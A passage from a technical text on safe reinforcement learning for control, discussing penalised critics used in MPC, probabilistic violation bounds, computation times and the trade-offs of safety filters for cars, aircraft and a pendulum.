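| Action governor | Model and large control-invariant set | One-step optimisation |
| Predictive filter | Model and terminal set, which can be small | Optimisation over the whole horizon |
| Learned safety layer | Varied one-step data and a margin for inertia | A formula |
| POLICEd RL | Bound on nonlinearity and relative degree 1 | Only the policy network |

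### A penalised critic inside MPC

A designer can also give the learned functions to an MPC controller instead of filtering the finished policy. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained an actor and a critic with a collision penalty, weighted at 1,000 for a small car with a laser scanner and 1,500 for a model aircraft with a depth camera. They used the critic as the terminal cost of a nonlinear MPC controller. On the aircraft, the actor also supplied the initial guess for each plan.

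For each plan, the controller samples many possible trajectories and computes a 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of a violation. The aircraft's controller uses this bound as a constraint and accepts only plans for which it is at most 10%. To ensure that the plan makes progress, it also requires a statistical upper bound on the critic's expected value at the end of the plan to be below the critic's value at the start. The earlier version on the car still uses a penalty, adding the weighted violation bound to the objective, but bases it on a fresh prediction for each plan.

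The table compares the car's penalised actor with the combined controller. The first two rows cover 100 simulated environments each, and the other rows cover 20 real environments each. For the last row, Polevoy and colleagues trained the networks for a car with a wheelbase of 0.5 m instead of 0.33 m.

| Test | Actor alone: success / stuck / violation | Combined: success / stuck / violation |
|---|---|---|
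| Scattered obstacles | 90% / 3% / 7% | 97% / 3% / 0% |
| Concave traps | 82% / 2% / 16% | 93% / 7% / 0% |
| Real car | 85% / 0% / 15% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| Real car, wrong wheelbase in training | 70% / 0% / 30% | 80% / 20% / 0% |

The combined controller had no violations, but the true rate could still be as high as 3% in the tests with 100 runs and 14% in those with 20. In the harder tests, the car sometimes got stuck instead of colliding. The critic made this much less common. With a simple quadratic terminal cost in place of the critic, the controller also avoided every violation but got stuck in 24% of the scattered environments and 53% of the traps.

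With the combined controller, the aircraft reached its goal without a violation in 90% of simulated runs, compared with 81% for the actor alone. When Polevoy and colleagues added a horizontal obstacle, which was absent from training, the success rates were 76% and 46%. In ten real environments, the rates were 80% and 40%. Without the actor's initial guess, the combined controller succeeded in only 3% of simulated runs. Polevoy and colleagues suggest that the critic is unreliable on trajectories far from those the actor produces.

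### Why the penalised critic is still useful

Polevoy and colleagues also analyse why a critic trained with a penalty can guide a controller that enforces the limit. They argue that if the penalty weight is large enough, some allowed input close to the penalised optimum still lowers the value function.

For a policy $\pi$, let $J_\ell(\pi)$ be its expected ordinary cost and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected discounted violation. The policy $\pi_p$ that is optimal for weight $p$ has a penalised total no higher than that of any other policy. Since its ordinary cost is not negative,

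$$J_c(\pi_p)\ \le\ \frac{J_\ell(\pi)}{p}+J_c(\pi).$$

If some policy never violates the limit and has a cost of 50, a weight of 1,000 keeps the penalised optimum's expected violation to at most 0.05. A small total violation means the violation at the current step is also small, so the optimal input must be close to an allowed one. If the value function is continuous, inputs close enough to the optimal one also lower the expected value. Similarly, in the static problem, a quadratic weight of 99 puts the penalised minimum at 1.01, just beyond the limit, but moving from 0 to the allowed point 1 still lowers the cost from 4 to 1.

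The proof needs strong assumptions. Discounting must be weak enough for the optimal input to lower the value, and the value function must not jump at the edge of the viability kernel, as it can with a fixed penalty. The proof also assumes a minimum size for the neighbourhood in which inputs lower the value, and then raises the weight. But a larger weight can make the value function steeper and shrink that neighbourhood. The result applies to exact functions, but the experiments used fitted ones.

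Each probability bound covers a single plan of about a second, given what the sensors currently detect. Polevoy and colleagues state that the bounds do not guarantee safety over an infinite horizon.

### The cost of computing each input

He and colleagues timed their penalised controllers against several of these methods on the pendulum between elastic walls, averaging over 100 random starting states and 50 steps. They ran everything in MATLAB on the same computer. The actor with projected inputs was the fastest, at about 2.2 microseconds per step. The greedy policy took 26 to 28 milliseconds, depending on the type of critic. It was faster than hybrid MPC (MPC for the piecewise affine model), an action governor and a predictive safety filter. It was also faster than explicit MPC, which computes the solution for every state in advance but must then find the region that contains the current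 state. He and colleagues do not say whether the greedy policy was faster than nonlinear MPC, which was also in the comparison.

The size of the optimisation problems explains much of the difference. The problem for hybrid MPC with a horizon of eight steps had 28 binary variables and 328 inequalities. The problem for the greedy policy had 20 binary variables and 94 inequalities with a neural critic, and 7 binary variables and 73 inequalities with a critic made from the difference of two piecewise affine functions.

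The table below gives times for the larger, three-car problem. He et al. do not state the unit, but the pendulum times are in seconds.

| Controller | Average time per step | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid MPC, horizon of 4 | 0.159 | 0.459 |
| Hybrid MPC, horizon of 6 | 0.463 | 1.462 |
| Greedy policy, 15 units per layer | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Greedy policy, 30 units per layer | 0.549 | 1.390 |
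| Projected actor, 30 units per layer | 0.0008 | 0.0030 |
| Learned policy with predictive filter | 0.081 | 0.357 |

If these times are also in seconds, the longest MPC time exceeds the one-second control step, so the controller would sometimes respond too late. Learning saves a lot of time with the actor, but the greedy policy with the larger critic was slower on average than MPC with a horizon of six.

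The filtered policy stayed within the limits in only 85 of 100 runs, and its total cost was 35% higher than that of the greedy policy with networks of the same size. He and colleagues do not explain the unsafe runs. A predictive filter can guarantee safety only while its optimisation problem has a solution, and they say controllable sets are difficult to compute for this system. This result for one filter therefore does not show that a filter with a valid terminal set would fail.

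### Late corrections and lost optimality

He and colleagues object that filters generally put optimality and stability at risk. A filter minimises the change to the proposed input, which need not minimise the cost of the trip. Suppose a learned policy never brakes, and a governor makes the car brake at 5 m/s² for the last four seconds. If the cost is the squared deceleration integrated over time, the total is 100. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from 80 m takes eight seconds and reduces the total to 50. Both trajectories are safe, but the governor does not take their costs into account.

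Repeated small corrections can also stop a system from reaching its target. A filter may hold a robot in front of an obstacle while the learned policy keeps outputting commands to drive straight ahead. Cohen and Belta's barrier-function controller, for example, stayed out of the disc but did not converge to the target. A longer horizon helps if the route around the obstacle fits within it, and a critic can add information about what lies beyond the horizon. Stability requires a further condition, such as a suitable value function that decreases along each plan.

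Finding a valid barrier function is still the hardest part for many systems. It requires a control-invariant set, just as a certificate does, and a learned reachability value is not reliable enough to provide one. Designers often accept a smaller set they can verify, such as the car's set $d\ge v^2/8$ from the previous section. This set keeps the car safe with any brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², but adds 10 m to the distance required at 20 m/s.

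### Why designers keep the penalty during training

A filter used during training hides differences between bad proposals. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the filter changes proposals to brake at 0, 1 or 2 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², so they all lead to the same cost and the learner has no reason to prefer one. The formula of Dalal and colleagues has the same effect when a limit is active, because changing the proposal along $g$ does not change the corrected input. They still observed that the spaceship needed fewer corrections as training went on.

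A penalty on the proposed input or on the size of the correction restores the difference. In the example, a penalty of $(2.5-b)^2$ falls from 6.25 to 0.25 as the proposed braking $b$ rises from 0 to 2. If the designer trains the policy in a simulator without a filter, the policy also learns from the usual violation penalty to brake early or take a different route, so the filter has less to correct during operation.

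With a valid filter, the penalty weight no longer has to guarantee safety, so the designer can choose it to help the policy learn. In So and Fan's tests, the lower weight produced the better policy but left about a third of the runs unsafe. A designer could keep that weight and use the filter to prevent violations in runs that start from viable states. If the filter still intervenes often, the policy needs more training or a different weight.
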